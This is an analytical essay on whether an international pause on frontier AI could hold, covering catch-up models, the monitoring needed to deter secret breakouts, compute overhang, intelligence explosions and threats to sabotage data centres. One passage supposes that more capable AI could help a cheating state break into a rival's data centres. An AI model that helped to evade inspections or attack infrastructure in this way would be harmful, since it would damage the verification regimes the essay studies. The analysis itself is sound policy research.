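In Gan's model, a follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability, a, each month. The follower also learns from the leader, for instance by using published methods, training on the outputs of the leader's models or stealing secrets. Gan calls this diffusion and assumes that it closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining capability gap, G, each month. The follower therefore advances by a + δG per month.

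When the leader stops, the gap shrinks at that speed:

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

If the gap is G₀ when the leader stops, then after t months it is:

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + δG₀/a) / δ

Suppose the follower is 100 points behind, its own research adds 3.4 points a month, and diffusion closes 13 per cent of the gap each month. The follower starts by gaining 16.4 points a month, but diffusion slows as it runs out of things to copy. After 6 months it is 32 points behind and gaining only about 7.5 points a month, so it needs about 12 months to close the whole gap. At its starting speed it would have needed about 6 months, which is also the leader's raw lead if the two were previously advancing at the same speed.

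The more a follower relies on copying, the longer a halted leader stays ahead. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the raw American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Gan works backward through the formula to find how much of China's progress would have to come from diffusion for both estimates to be right.

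| Raw lead | Catch-up time | Share of the follower's progress from diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 94% |
| 6 months | 12 months | 80% |
| 8 months | 12 months | 58% |

His full model, in which AI also speeds up AI research, starts with a six-month lead and gives a share of 81 per cent. Nobody has measured this share directly. A share that high also implies that the follower's own research is very weak, equal to what the leader could do with 1.7 per cent of its compute. If China's own research is stronger than that, a leader that pauses has less time.

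### Slowing down alone

A leader in this position could pause alone for up to 12 months and still be ahead when it restarted. Gan's scenario begins when AI can automate software engineering and ends when AI surpasses top human experts in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. If the leader spends a 12-month pause on safety research while the follower races, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 80 to 29 per cent. A mutual pause of the same length lowers it only slightly further, to 27 per cent, but a mutual pause can last longer, and one of 36 months lowers it to 2.3 per cent.

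These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes its programme. If the follower finishes too, the risk after the leader pauses alone is 94 per cent. That falls to 47 per cent if the follower also adopts half of what the leader learns about safety, so sharing that research could matter more than the pause.

A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead but lose most of its time to react. If it advances at a steady speed v, the gap settles towards (v − a)/δ. In the example above, a leader moving at 5 points a month would always stay ahead, because the follower's own research adds only 3.4. But the gap would shrink from 100 points towards 12, and the catch-up time from 12 months towards 3.

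Better security could lengthen catch-up time by making it harder to copy the leader. In the full model, halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which is roughly what tighter chip controls might do, adds 1.3 months. If the leader uses the time gained from better security for a longer pause, the risk falls from 29 to 18 per cent. Gan doesn't estimate the cost of either measure or assess whether it is feasible.

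Some domestic limits make the world less safe when a rival races. Gan tests several limits based on proposals from the AI Futures Project, including a monthly cap on the risk a company may create and a rule that AI research may use only models that are several months old.

| Policy in the leading country | Global risk of catastrophe | Percentage points caused by the follower |
|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% | 13 |
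| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 47 |
| Only older models for AI research | 87% | 36 |
| 12-month pause, all compute for customers | 71% | 18 |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 31 |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 10 |

Without a follower, the risk ceiling would cut the leader's risk from 75 to 65 per cent, and the rule on older models would cut it to 68 per cent. Both limits slow the leader mainly near the end, when models are most capable and each month is most dangerous. This gives the follower, which learns about safety only half as fast, time to build equally dangerous models. Fixed shares of compute work better because they spread the delay over the whole period.

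The AI Futures Project wants most of the delay to come late, because AI can do more of the safety research by then, which makes each extra month worth more. It accepts that earlier delay might be better if rivals can easily steal or copy the leader's models. It would also relax the ceiling if China accelerated, an adjustment that Gan doesn't test.

A regulator might try to limit the follower's opportunity by combining the risk ceiling with a deadline for development. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), finds that no regulator can guarantee both without knowing that the productivity of safety research will meet some minimum. If it falls short, either the risk must exceed the ceiling or development must run past the deadline.

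### The same gap, but less time

Now suppose both countries pause. Neither improves its models, so the gap stays the same. But they keep building data centres. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute makes research only twice as fast, so each country's research capacity doubles every year.

A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause therefore has the same models and the same distance to cover, but its own research is twice as fast. In the simple example, a rises from 3.4 to 6.8 points a month, and the catch-up time falls from 12 months to about 8. If the follower waits another year, the catch-up time is about 5 months. The time falls by less than half each year because diffusion doesn't speed up. Gan's full model gives similar catch-up times of 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.61 at month 12 and 5.74 at month 24.

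Inspectors who need ten months to notice a secret programme would therefore have two months to spare at the start, but a year later they would be more than a month late.

Each month, the follower would need less time to overtake the leader. Governments that judged the balance of power by comparing the two countries' best models would miss this change, which is the shift in power that Powell warns about.

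### Paying for deterrence

To find out how long the rivals would keep to the pause, Gan gives them these payoffs, with the leader's first:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Gan derives the payoffs by valuing survival at 1 and full control over the world that follows at another 4. The two countries share control equally unless only one advances, in which case that country gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Each country therefore gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause, while a country that advances alone gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2.

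Before they pause, the countries agree on a level of monitoring, m, which is the average number of times a month that inspectors would find a secret programme if there were one. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m. If one country cheats and inspectors find out within the response window, w, the other restarts and both get the race payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because a country that waited instead would get only 0.6. If inspectors don't find out in time, the cheat gets 3.2.

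The chance that a cheat escapes detection for the whole window is e^(−mw). For cheating not to pay, the following must hold:

3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

This simplifies to e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5/2.2, so mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Gan calls this number ξ, a measure of how tempting a breakout is. The countries need monitoring of at least ξ/w, so halving the response window doubles the monitoring they need.

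Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither side will accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than 1.5. That means m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. If the leader can restart immediately, the window equals the follower's catch-up time, which falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause.

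| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Value of cooperating after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 24 the countries could still deter cheating, but doing so would leave each with 0.70, less than the 1.0 from a race, so they would prefer to race.

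The minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating would still leave a breakout with a 68 per cent chance of success. Cheating raises a party's payoff by only 0.7 if it succeeds (from 2.5 to 3.2) but lowers it by 1.5 if inspectors catch it, so a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable. At the start of the pause, inspectors would on average need 31 months to find a secret programme.

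This protects a country only if its rival values the outcomes as Gan assumes and does the same calculation. If a rival cared less about catastrophe, or broke the pause for domestic reasons, its breakout would probably succeed. Even if both countries spent the most they were willing to at the start, a breakout would still succeed 51 per cent of the time. To bring that down to 10 per cent, they would need six times the minimum monitoring, which would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what cooperation is worth to it.

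Even with adequate monitoring, both countries will still race if each expects the other to. So in this example, compliance could last 18.9 months if the two already trust each other enough to begin.

### What changes the date

Gan varies the main assumptions one at a time.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
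| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The leader needs 1 month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs 2 months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every 3 months instead of 6 | 10.9 |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

If monitoring costs half as much, the game stops at month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause, because too little time then remains for a breakout to succeed before the leader restarts on schedule.

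The cost of monitoring matters a great deal, and Gan's figure of 27 is an assumption. Rodriguez and Cox, describing Plan A, put the initial verification hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, which would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. That seems small next to the benefit of cooperation in Gan's model, which includes a 30-point cut in the risk of catastrophe. If expense were the only drawback, governments could probably afford a pause longer than 19 months. But hardware in known data centres won't reveal a hidden one. Gan also leaves out the risk that inspectors might learn military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider a main reason arms control is rare.

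Each month that the leader takes to restart shortens the pause by about four months, because it uses up part of a window that is already shrinking. The Americans took almost eight months to resume atmospheric nuclear tests. If an AI leader took as long to restart, it would have only about four months at the start of the pause to detect a violation, which is too little time for the agreement to hold in this example.

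An agreement between near equals is harder to sustain. In the next table, the follower is still six months behind but copies less and does more of its own research.

| Follower's progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 81% (main example) | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| None | 6.0 months | never |
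| None, and as much compute as the leader | 4.4 months | never |

The finding that better security helps the leader applies when security slows the follower. A follower that can keep up without copying is harder to deter. Deterring the follower in the last row takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, a pause could begin, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

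If the two countries have equally capable models, any secret advance immediately puts the one that cheats ahead. Gan therefore asks how big a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead is six months of full-speed progress, no pause can hold. If it is nine months, a pause can hold until month 5.7, and if it is twelve, until month 12.4.

How long the pause can hold also depends on who is expected to win a race. If the leader would end up with 55 per cent of control instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the pause can hold only until month 10.8, or month 2.9 at 60 per cent. The leader could offset this by offering the follower a larger share. If a race would still divide control equally but the agreement promised the follower 55 per cent, the pause would extend from month 18.9 to about month 25 on Gan's other numbers, because the follower would have more to lose by cheating.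 The leader would accept because it would still do better than in a race.

It also helps if both countries do the same safety research, for a similar reason. In Gan's scenario, if the follower matches the leader's safety work during a 36-month pause, the risk of catastrophe falls by about a third. Applying this cut to the game lowers the risk under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 per cent and raises the value of cooperation to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, and both countries will pay more for monitoring, so they can tolerate a window of 5.44 months and the pause can hold until month 25.5. Inspecting the safety research would add to the cost of monitoring, but the change is still worthwhile if the increase is less than 27 per cent.

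### When the threat to restart isn't credible

The risks in the game are lower than those in Gan's own scenario, where a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level of risk, with the game's other values unchanged, a race is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2, while waiting as the rival advances is worth at least 0. A country that caught its rival cheating would therefore prefer to do nothing. The rival would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it from cheating.

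Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. The pause can then hold until month 10.4. For the first six months, the agreement would have to rely on something else, perhaps trust or another penalty such as sanctions.

If a race has only a 28 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the threat to restart it is credible from the first day, but the countries have less reason to pay for a pause. The pause can then hold for only 0.1 months, or 5.3 months if monitoring costs half as much. In the main example, it can hold for 19 months partly because the risks are high enough to make cooperation valuable but low enough to make racing a credible threat.

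The danger of breaking out alone, which Gan puts at 20 per cent in the main example, also matters. If it were above 34 per cent, a breakout would be worth less than the 2.5 from cooperation, so neither country would gain by cheating on a rival that kept its word. The game would then resemble Carlsmith's stag hunt, in which inspection mainly reassures each side about the other.

### Would overtaking the leader be enough to win?

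Gan's result depends most on the assumption that a follower wins a decisive advantage by passing the leader's frozen models. He points out that this assumption is false in his own scenario if winning means finishing first. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing until the pause ends at month 36, the follower passes the frozen models after a year and stays ahead for the next two. The leader still finishes first, at month 39.6.

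The follower loses because, once ahead, it has nobody to copy and does research only 13 per cent as fast as the leader would with equally capable models. A leader that discovered the violation a month too late could therefore restart and regain the lead. This can't happen in the game, where a late discovery is no better than none. A response window that closes as soon as the follower overtakes the leader is probably too strict when the follower is this weak.

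A temporary lead could still be decisive if the follower could use it before the leader recovered. For instance, more capable AI might help the follower break into the leader's data centres. This is a serious possibility because the models in Gan's scenario can already automate software engineering when the pause begins. But a small lead is unlikely to be enough, and the follower would need further months to build a useful advantage, which would leave more time to respond.

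If only finishing first counts, the leader is the more dangerous cheat. In the main example, Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a secret advance by the leader. But the leader's compute grows too, so if it had to complete its whole programme to win, it would need 18 months at the start of the pause and 6.5 months by month 24. By Gan's formula, the pause could then hold until month 22.8. Replacing his most doubtful assumption changes who is likely to cheat but moves the date by only about four months.

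The values that Gan assigns to survival and control have no evidence behind them, as he acknowledges. Recalculating with different values for control, and leaving everything else the same, gives these approximate results:

| Value of control (survival = 1) | Response window needed | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | cheating never pays |
| 3 | 4.6 months | 30 |
| 4 (Gan's figure) | 6.9 months | 19 |
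| 5 | 8.1 months | 14 |
| 20 | 6.7 months | 20 |

As control becomes more valuable, the pause at first gets shorter, as critics of a slowdown would expect. But a country that values control very highly also has more to lose in a race, so it will pay more for monitoring. By the time control is worth 20, this second effect has cancelled out the first.

### How much compute could a cheat hide?

In Gan's model, a cheating follower uses its entire normal research programme, and that programme keeps growing. This could happen if a country secretly used its declared data centres for forbidden work. It is much less plausible if inspectors monitor those data centres and the country has to rely on hidden chips.

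Plan A assumes monitoring of this kind. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that a project using the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors couldn't trace would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Gan's formula gives a shorter time for the easier task of passing the leader's frozen models. If the follower can use only 1.5 per cent of its chips, its own research is about an eighth as fast, and its catch-up time in the simple example rises from 12 to about 27 months. That time would not shrink as the pause went on, as long as inspectors kept new chips out of the hidden project.

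Even 27 months may be an underestimate, because the calculation assumes that the project can copy the leader as quickly as before. Using a copied method also takes compute.

Estimates of how much a country could hide vary widely. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute if it began a year before the deal. The median is 1.5 million H100 chips or their equivalent, before allowing for the chance of discovery. *Is a pause enforceable* finds that inspectors could probably detect anything above about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody actively conceals it. The higher figure is safer to plan for, because a government that planned to cheat would conceal its chips.

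### Shorter terms and tighter limits

Gan suggests that a longer agreement could require faster detection as time passes, or schedule an earlier restart. In his main example, a pause of less than 12 months would keep the leader ahead even without monitoring, because a follower that cheated from the first day would not have time to overtake it. If the pause were extended, a secret programme that began in the first term could overtake the leader in the second, so inspectors would have to establish before each renewal that nobody had already started one.

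Finke recommends a pause of fixed length, after which a new organisation, set up at the start, would specify the conditions for resuming development. On Gan's numbers, the pause could work without monitoring only if it lasted less than a year. The organisation would also have to decide quickly, because catch-up time keeps falling while the parties argue about whether to resume.

*AI breakout time* (2026) proposes to control the response window directly. It would limit how capable permitted models can be, so that a well-funded team would need two to three years to get from the most capable one to gravely dangerous AI. Because nobody can estimate this time accurately, the paper aims for two to three years to be confident of at least one. If somebody published a better training method, the parties would lower the limit by deleting the most capable models or allowing each developer fewer chips.

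In Gan's model, the same rule would require the parties to stop adding compute that a cheater could use for research. The model's catch-up time falls only because that compute keeps growing, so holding it constant would also keep the response window constant. Plan A instead keeps adding chips during its pause from 2035 to 2040 and relies on inspectors to prevent their use in forbidden research.

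## Does computing power that builds up during a pause make its collapse worse?

Plan A keeps adding chips while it holds back AI's capabilities. If the agreement collapsed, developers would resume racing with far more computing power than they had when they stopped. This is a hardware overhang, which consists of chips, data centres and electricity that the rules keep out of frontier development. There can also be a software overhang, which consists of methods that researchers know but the rules forbid.

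A treaty can let hardware accumulate without banned methods, or the reverse, depending on what it restricts. Hardware accumulates if the treaty bans large training runs but leaves chipmakers alone, and banned methods accumulate if it stops chip production but lets researchers keep publishing.

Extra chips let a violator train larger models and run more copies of the models it already has. A reader of AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips but could run it on about 8, so the training cluster could have run more than 1,000 copies. Once AI can do AI research, each extra copy can work on it too. Banned methods could help even sooner, because the violator only has to start using them.

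### An objection from 2023

Opponents of a pause were already arguing in 2023 that the computing power built up during it would make its collapse worse. They expected governments to restrict AI training but not hardware, because graphics chips are also used in consumer electronics and scientific computers. From 2006 to 2021, the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, the same sum would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause, and 256 times as much after a twenty-year pause. If governments then lifted the restrictions all at once, AI could advance so quickly that researchers would have little time to find and fix the faults of one generation before the next arrived.

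AI Impacts, a research group, argues that the size of the leap depends on how developers recover. A developer that stops for five years might quickly reach the level it would have reached anyway, or it might resume at its old pace and stay five years behind. AI Impacts expects something in between. A paused developer misses the chance to learn from each training run how to do a bigger one, and it also misses out on revenue, staff and help from newer AI. The leap also depends on how the limits end. An overhang does no harm while the limits hold, and it does much less harm if governments raise them gradually than if they lift them all at once.

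AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) then looked for precedents in several hundred graphs of technological progress. A precedent would show a clear trend, a pause with an outside cause such as war or regulation, and then a burst of growth back to the trend. It found no clear example.

The closest case was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped attempts on the record while engineers were developing jet engines for aircraft. The record then improved little until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke it and two years of very fast progress followed. But the record didn't quite return to its old trend before it stalled again. The graph for fibre-optic cables fits the pattern better, but that pause had a technical cause, because the next generation of cable needed three design changes at once. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it,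 although factories had improved a great deal during its 13 years.

The naval treaties provide little usable evidence of an overhang, although they look like an obvious candidate. After a reader suggested them, the search turned up tonnage figures that seemed to show an overhang in the US Navy, and perhaps the Italian one, but in no other great power's. The figures were dropped because they mixed warships with auxiliary vessels and were sometimes wrong by a factor of about ten. Even good figures would mainly have reflected how much governments were willing to spend as war approached, as American building after 1936 did.

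AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments tend to extend temporary bans and usually keep some restrictions after lifting them. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences temporarily banned experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Strict guidelines replaced the ban a year later, and the rules are still tighter than before the ban. A ban also drives away investors and skilled staff. If the banned technology accounted for much of the demand for some input, such as chips, that input will improve more slowly too.

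These reasons apply well to a complete halt but poorly to Plan A. Under Plan A, companies keep buying chips and selling AI services, so investors and researchers have little reason to leave. The feared collapse would also be sudden, with no legislature deciding which restrictions to keep. A reader of AI Impacts also pointed out that progress in most technologies depends on research into that technology, but progress in AI may depend on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. The historical search therefore gives some reassurance about pauses that shrink an industry, but not about a pause that lets it grow.

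### From a year to half a day

In July 2026, Tom Davidson applied the objection to Plan A in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. He compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with dry wood. The fire represents a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI automates AI research and each improvement speeds up the next. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that this feedback could overcome the diminishing returns that normally slow research. Because the improvements are to software, developers wouldn't have to wait for new chip factories.

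Under Plan A, compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030, or roughly 100-fold by the start of 2033. Growth then slows, but compute still increases another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson treats software progress as paused throughout, and reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The 100-fold increase by 2033 is two tenfold steps, so it would make an explosion about 25 times as fast. The total increase by 2040 is 10,000-fold, or four steps, which would make it about 625 times as fast.

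An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take 15 days in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. A year is a reasonable starting point by the plan's own account. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, as wanting to spread development over perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year".

These figures are breakout times. If inspectors need a month to notice a violation and the other government needs another month to respond, the response takes effect with ten months to spare in 2030 but more than six weeks too late in 2033. Gan's response window also shrinks during a pause, but only by about half in two years.

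A short explosion also makes a small head start more valuable. If a rival starts a week after the violator, that delay is 2 per cent of an explosion that lasts a year and almost half of one that lasts 15 days. If the explosion lasts 14 hours, the rival starts six days after it has finished. A government that suspects its rival is preparing to break the pause may therefore break it first, even if it would prefer that neither did, as in Schelling's account of the fear of surprise attack.

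Banned algorithms add to the temptation to break the agreement. Under Plan A, companies can research new algorithms if they publish them, and the countries in the agreement then decide which are too dangerous to use. A violator could adopt all the banned algorithms at once. The other side would have read the same papers and could adopt them too. That would help it catch up in a slow explosion, but not in one that ended before it had decided to act.

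More projects would also be able to break out. Davidson expects a growing number of companies and countries to acquire the necessary chips and methods during the 2030s. If each project had an independent 1 per cent chance of breaking out in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 2 per cent with two projects and 18 per cent with twenty. The two main rivals would also be more evenly matched, with China having more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040, compared with about a tenth before the deal. Roussel and colleagues found that the temptation to race is strongest between near equals.

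### How much depends on the fivefold estimate?

If each tenfold increase in compute makes the explosion s times as fast, and compute has grown by a factor of G, an explosion that would have taken a year takes:

1 year ÷ s^(log₁₀ G)

The table shows the result for several values of s. The last column gives the date when the explosion becomes shorter than two months and the response in the example above would therefore come too late.

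| Speed-up per tenfold increase in compute | Length in 2033 | Length in 2040 | Shorter than two months from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | 23 days | autumn 2033 |
| 3.2 | 5 weeks | 4 days | spring 2032 |
| 5 (the estimate Davidson uses) | 15 days | 14 hours | summer 2031 |
| 10 | 4 days | 53 minutes | early 2031 |

The second row follows from Gan's assumption that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. The length in 2040 is extremely sensitive to s, so the 14-hour estimate is too uncertain to plan around. The date at which a two-month response becomes too slow is much less sensitive. Cutting the speed-up from five to two delays that date by only about two years.

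The growth of compute is also uncertain. Davidson's range for the plan's growth rate after 2033 implies a total increase of between about 2,500-fold and 40,000-fold by 2040. At a fivefold speed-up, the explosion would then last between 5 hours and a day and a half, so this uncertainty makes little practical difference.

A bigger doubt is whether extra compute can speed up every part of the process. Some experiments take a fixed time however many chips a developer has, and researchers have to wait for the results. To fit a year of progress into a day, AI would have to find a way around almost every such delay at the first attempt. If a tenth of the original year were delays that compute can't shorten, the explosion would take 50 days in 2033 and 37 days in 2040. If they made up a fifth, the explosion would always take at least 73 days, so a two-month response would always arrive in time.

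So the case for a catastrophic overhang depends more on these delays than on the exact speed-up, and nobody has measured those delays for AI that does its own research. The explosion may also be even shorter than the table shows. By 2035, AI under Plan A would match top human experts at almost every task, so a violator would have less left to do than one that started in 2030. An explosion that began in 2035 might therefore take less than a year even without the extra chips.

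### Which input should grow?

Plan A lets hardware grow partly so that developers can use safer but less efficient methods, such as keeping models' reasoning readable by humans. Davidson accepts that this benefit is large, but he thinks researchers will eventually also have to learn to align models whose reasoning is unreadable. Otherwise, anyone willing to break the ban on unreadable reasoning could still use the more efficient method.

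Growth in legal compute also makes a secret project relatively smaller. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that China could hide about 0.5 per cent of the world's AI compute when a deal begins. If legal compute then grew 100-fold and the hidden stock stayed the same, that share would fall to about 0.005 per cent. The hidden chips would be as powerful as before, but their owner would face rivals with far more AI working on defence, research and inspection.

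Davidson leans towards the opposite arrangement, at least at first. Governments would ban new AI chips and chip factories, and let capabilities grow slowly through better software. If the pause then collapsed, the world would have roughly as much compute as when the pause began. But software can leak. If algorithms became ten times as efficient and a hidden project obtained them, its 1.5 million chips would do the work of 15 million. To limit this risk, he suggests improving security, favouring algorithms that work only at large scale, and designing software to run badly on chips outside legal data centres.

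The AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A* invites somebody to write a scenario that limits compute instead of algorithms, and suggests that a compute limit might be easier to enforce.

Davidson's main argument for starting with software is that it keeps more options open. If researchers find that they can't make the new methods safe, governments can allow more chips later. If governments start with hardware and find that they can't prevent a breakout, they have to destroy chips and factories that have become hugely valuable. This argument is persuasive about hardware, but it leaves out that knowledge is even harder to take back, as Iran's progress with centrifuges showed. Governments that start with software gradually lose the ability to choose which methods exist.

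A cap on production can also be too loose to help. According to *Plan A by AI 2040* (2026), a broadly favourable review, the plan would limit the growth of robots and compute to fourfold a year. Compute could still grow 64-fold in three years. On the estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an explosion five times faster, that would shorten a one-year explosion to about 20 days. To keep the explosion longer than two months, governments would have to stop the growth of compute at about 13 times its starting level. If each tenfold increase only doubled the speed, they could let compute grow almost 400-fold.

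A complete halt could go further and shrink the stock of hardware. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, a reader proposed destroying many of the existing chips, the advanced factories and the machines that equip them, and dispersing the teams that know how to build them. The reader guessed that rebuilding the industry and training leading AI systems again would take 10 to 20 years, leaving time to revive a failed agreement. The reader also thought governments could control machines more reliably than research. As an example of the difficulty with research, the reader imagined an American regulator with 200 staff trying to judge a vague Indian paper on training data while companies elsewhere copied the method.

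One of Plan A's authors answered that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but it makes a hidden stock of chips more dangerous. A secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little in a world full of legal AI, but without that competition it might improve its algorithms for ten years and approach superintelligence unrivaled. The reader replied that AI chips wear out after about five years and that spies would probably find the project. Even if the project succeeded, it would then have to build robots and weapons in a world that had few, and other countries could see it doing so.

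Whichever input grows, governments can also plan how the limits will end. AI Impacts recommends thinking about this before imposing a ceiling, and prefers raising the ceiling gradually to removing it on a set date. Suppose that after a pause, there is 100 times as much compute as developers may use. If the ceiling rises fourfold every six months, developers will need about 20 months to reach full use, and regulators can stop at any step. A violator would ignore the schedule, so gradual lifting limits the jump in compute use when a pause ends as planned, but helps against a breakout only indirectly, by leaving less unused capacity at each moment.

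| | Breakout time | Covert projects | Cost of changing course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware grows, software held back | Falls quickly as chips accumulate | Hidden chips become a tiny share, but published methods help them | Very high, because governments must destroy valuable chips and factories |
| Software grows slowly, hardware capped | Falls as methods improve | Leaked methods make hidden chips more useful | Low for adding chips, but nobody can take back a discovery |
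| Chip industry dismantled | Longest for an open restart, perhaps 10 to 20 years | A small hidden stock could be decisive | Very high, because the industry takes years to rebuild |
| Limits rise in steps | Depends on how much capacity is unused at each step | Little direct effect | Low, because regulators can stop at the next step |

Plan A's remedy for its overhang is mutual assured compute destruction. Davidson's criticism is much weaker if the two sides would really carry it out, but he doubts they would.

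### How dangerous was the race anyway?

An overhang matters most to people who think the race would have been fairly safe without a pause. Davidson gives two extreme cases. In the first, an intelligence explosion is already 99 per cent likely to cause human extinction, so making it 100 times as fast can hardly make things worse. In the second, the risk of extinction is 10 per cent and a shortage of compute would have prevented a software-driven explosion altogether, so the extra chips could cause an explosion that would not otherwise have happened.

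The cases in between depend on how likely the agreement is to collapse. Let R be the risk of catastrophe in a race without a pause, b the chance that the agreement collapses, and H and C the risks if it holds and if it collapses. The agreement is worth having if:

(1 − b)H + bC < R

The table assumes the risk is 5 per cent if the agreement holds. It shows how high the risk after a collapse can be before the agreement is worse than racing.

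| Risk in a race without a pause | 20% chance of collapse | 50% chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 15% |
| 20% | 80% | 35% |
| 30% | any risk | 55% |
| 50% | any risk | 95% |
| 80% | any risk | any risk |

The right-hand column assumes a 50 per cent chance that the agreement breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years, an estimate given by one of Plan A's authors. On that assumption, someone who puts the risk of disaster from racing at 10 per cent should reject the agreement if the extra compute would raise the risk after a collapse above 15 per cent. If they put the risk from racing at 80 per cent, they should accept the agreement even if a collapse were certain to end in disaster.

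The date of the collapse also matters. If the 50 per cent chance is spread evenly over the ten years, the chance of a collapse is about 19 per cent before 2033 and 31 per cent between 2033 and 2040. So about three in five collapses would come after compute had grown 100-fold.

A late collapse is not necessarily more dangerous, though. *Plan A by AI 2040* objects that Davidson treats speed as a major cause of risk, when the risk may depend more on how well researchers understand alignment when the explosion starts. That understanding should improve with every year the agreement lasts. The review adds that an explosion doesn't automatically run at maximum speed, because people and AI systems have some influence over it. The first point is stronger, because a government that has just broken an agreement for fear of coming second is unlikely to go slowly but would still benefit from several more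 years of published safety research.

The risk that a deal will collapse is therefore a reason both for and against Plan A. *Executive summary* (hardlyworking1, 2026) quotes Plan A's recommendation of a full halt for people who expect the deal to be stable and see little safety benefit in building more capable AI early on. By that reasoning, an unstable deal favours Plan A, because the parties should learn what they can from capable AI before the deal fails. But the less stable the deal, the more likely the chips are to end up in a race. For someone who expects a collapse and thinks the original race was only moderately dangerous, capping hardware looks safer than Plan A, provided that inspectors can keep better software away from hidden chips.

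## Would threats to destroy data centres keep rivals to an agreement?

Plan A relies on each side being able to destroy the other's chips if the deal collapses. States could also threaten this without a deal. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that if one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear first strike.

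The sabotage could range from cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. In theory it would be rare, because a state that expects its rivals to wreck its project has little reason to race. The proposal also includes measures to keep the arrangement stable, such as building data centres in remote places and allowing inspections.

Critics at RAND objected that threats to destroy data centres are unilateral and coercive. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that capable nations would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could turn this impulse into stable deterrence.

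### How likely is sabotage to work?

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three claims, assuming the United States is in the lead and China makes the threats. He thinks it about 70 per cent likely that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates give the threat about a 25 per cent chance of working, and imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down.

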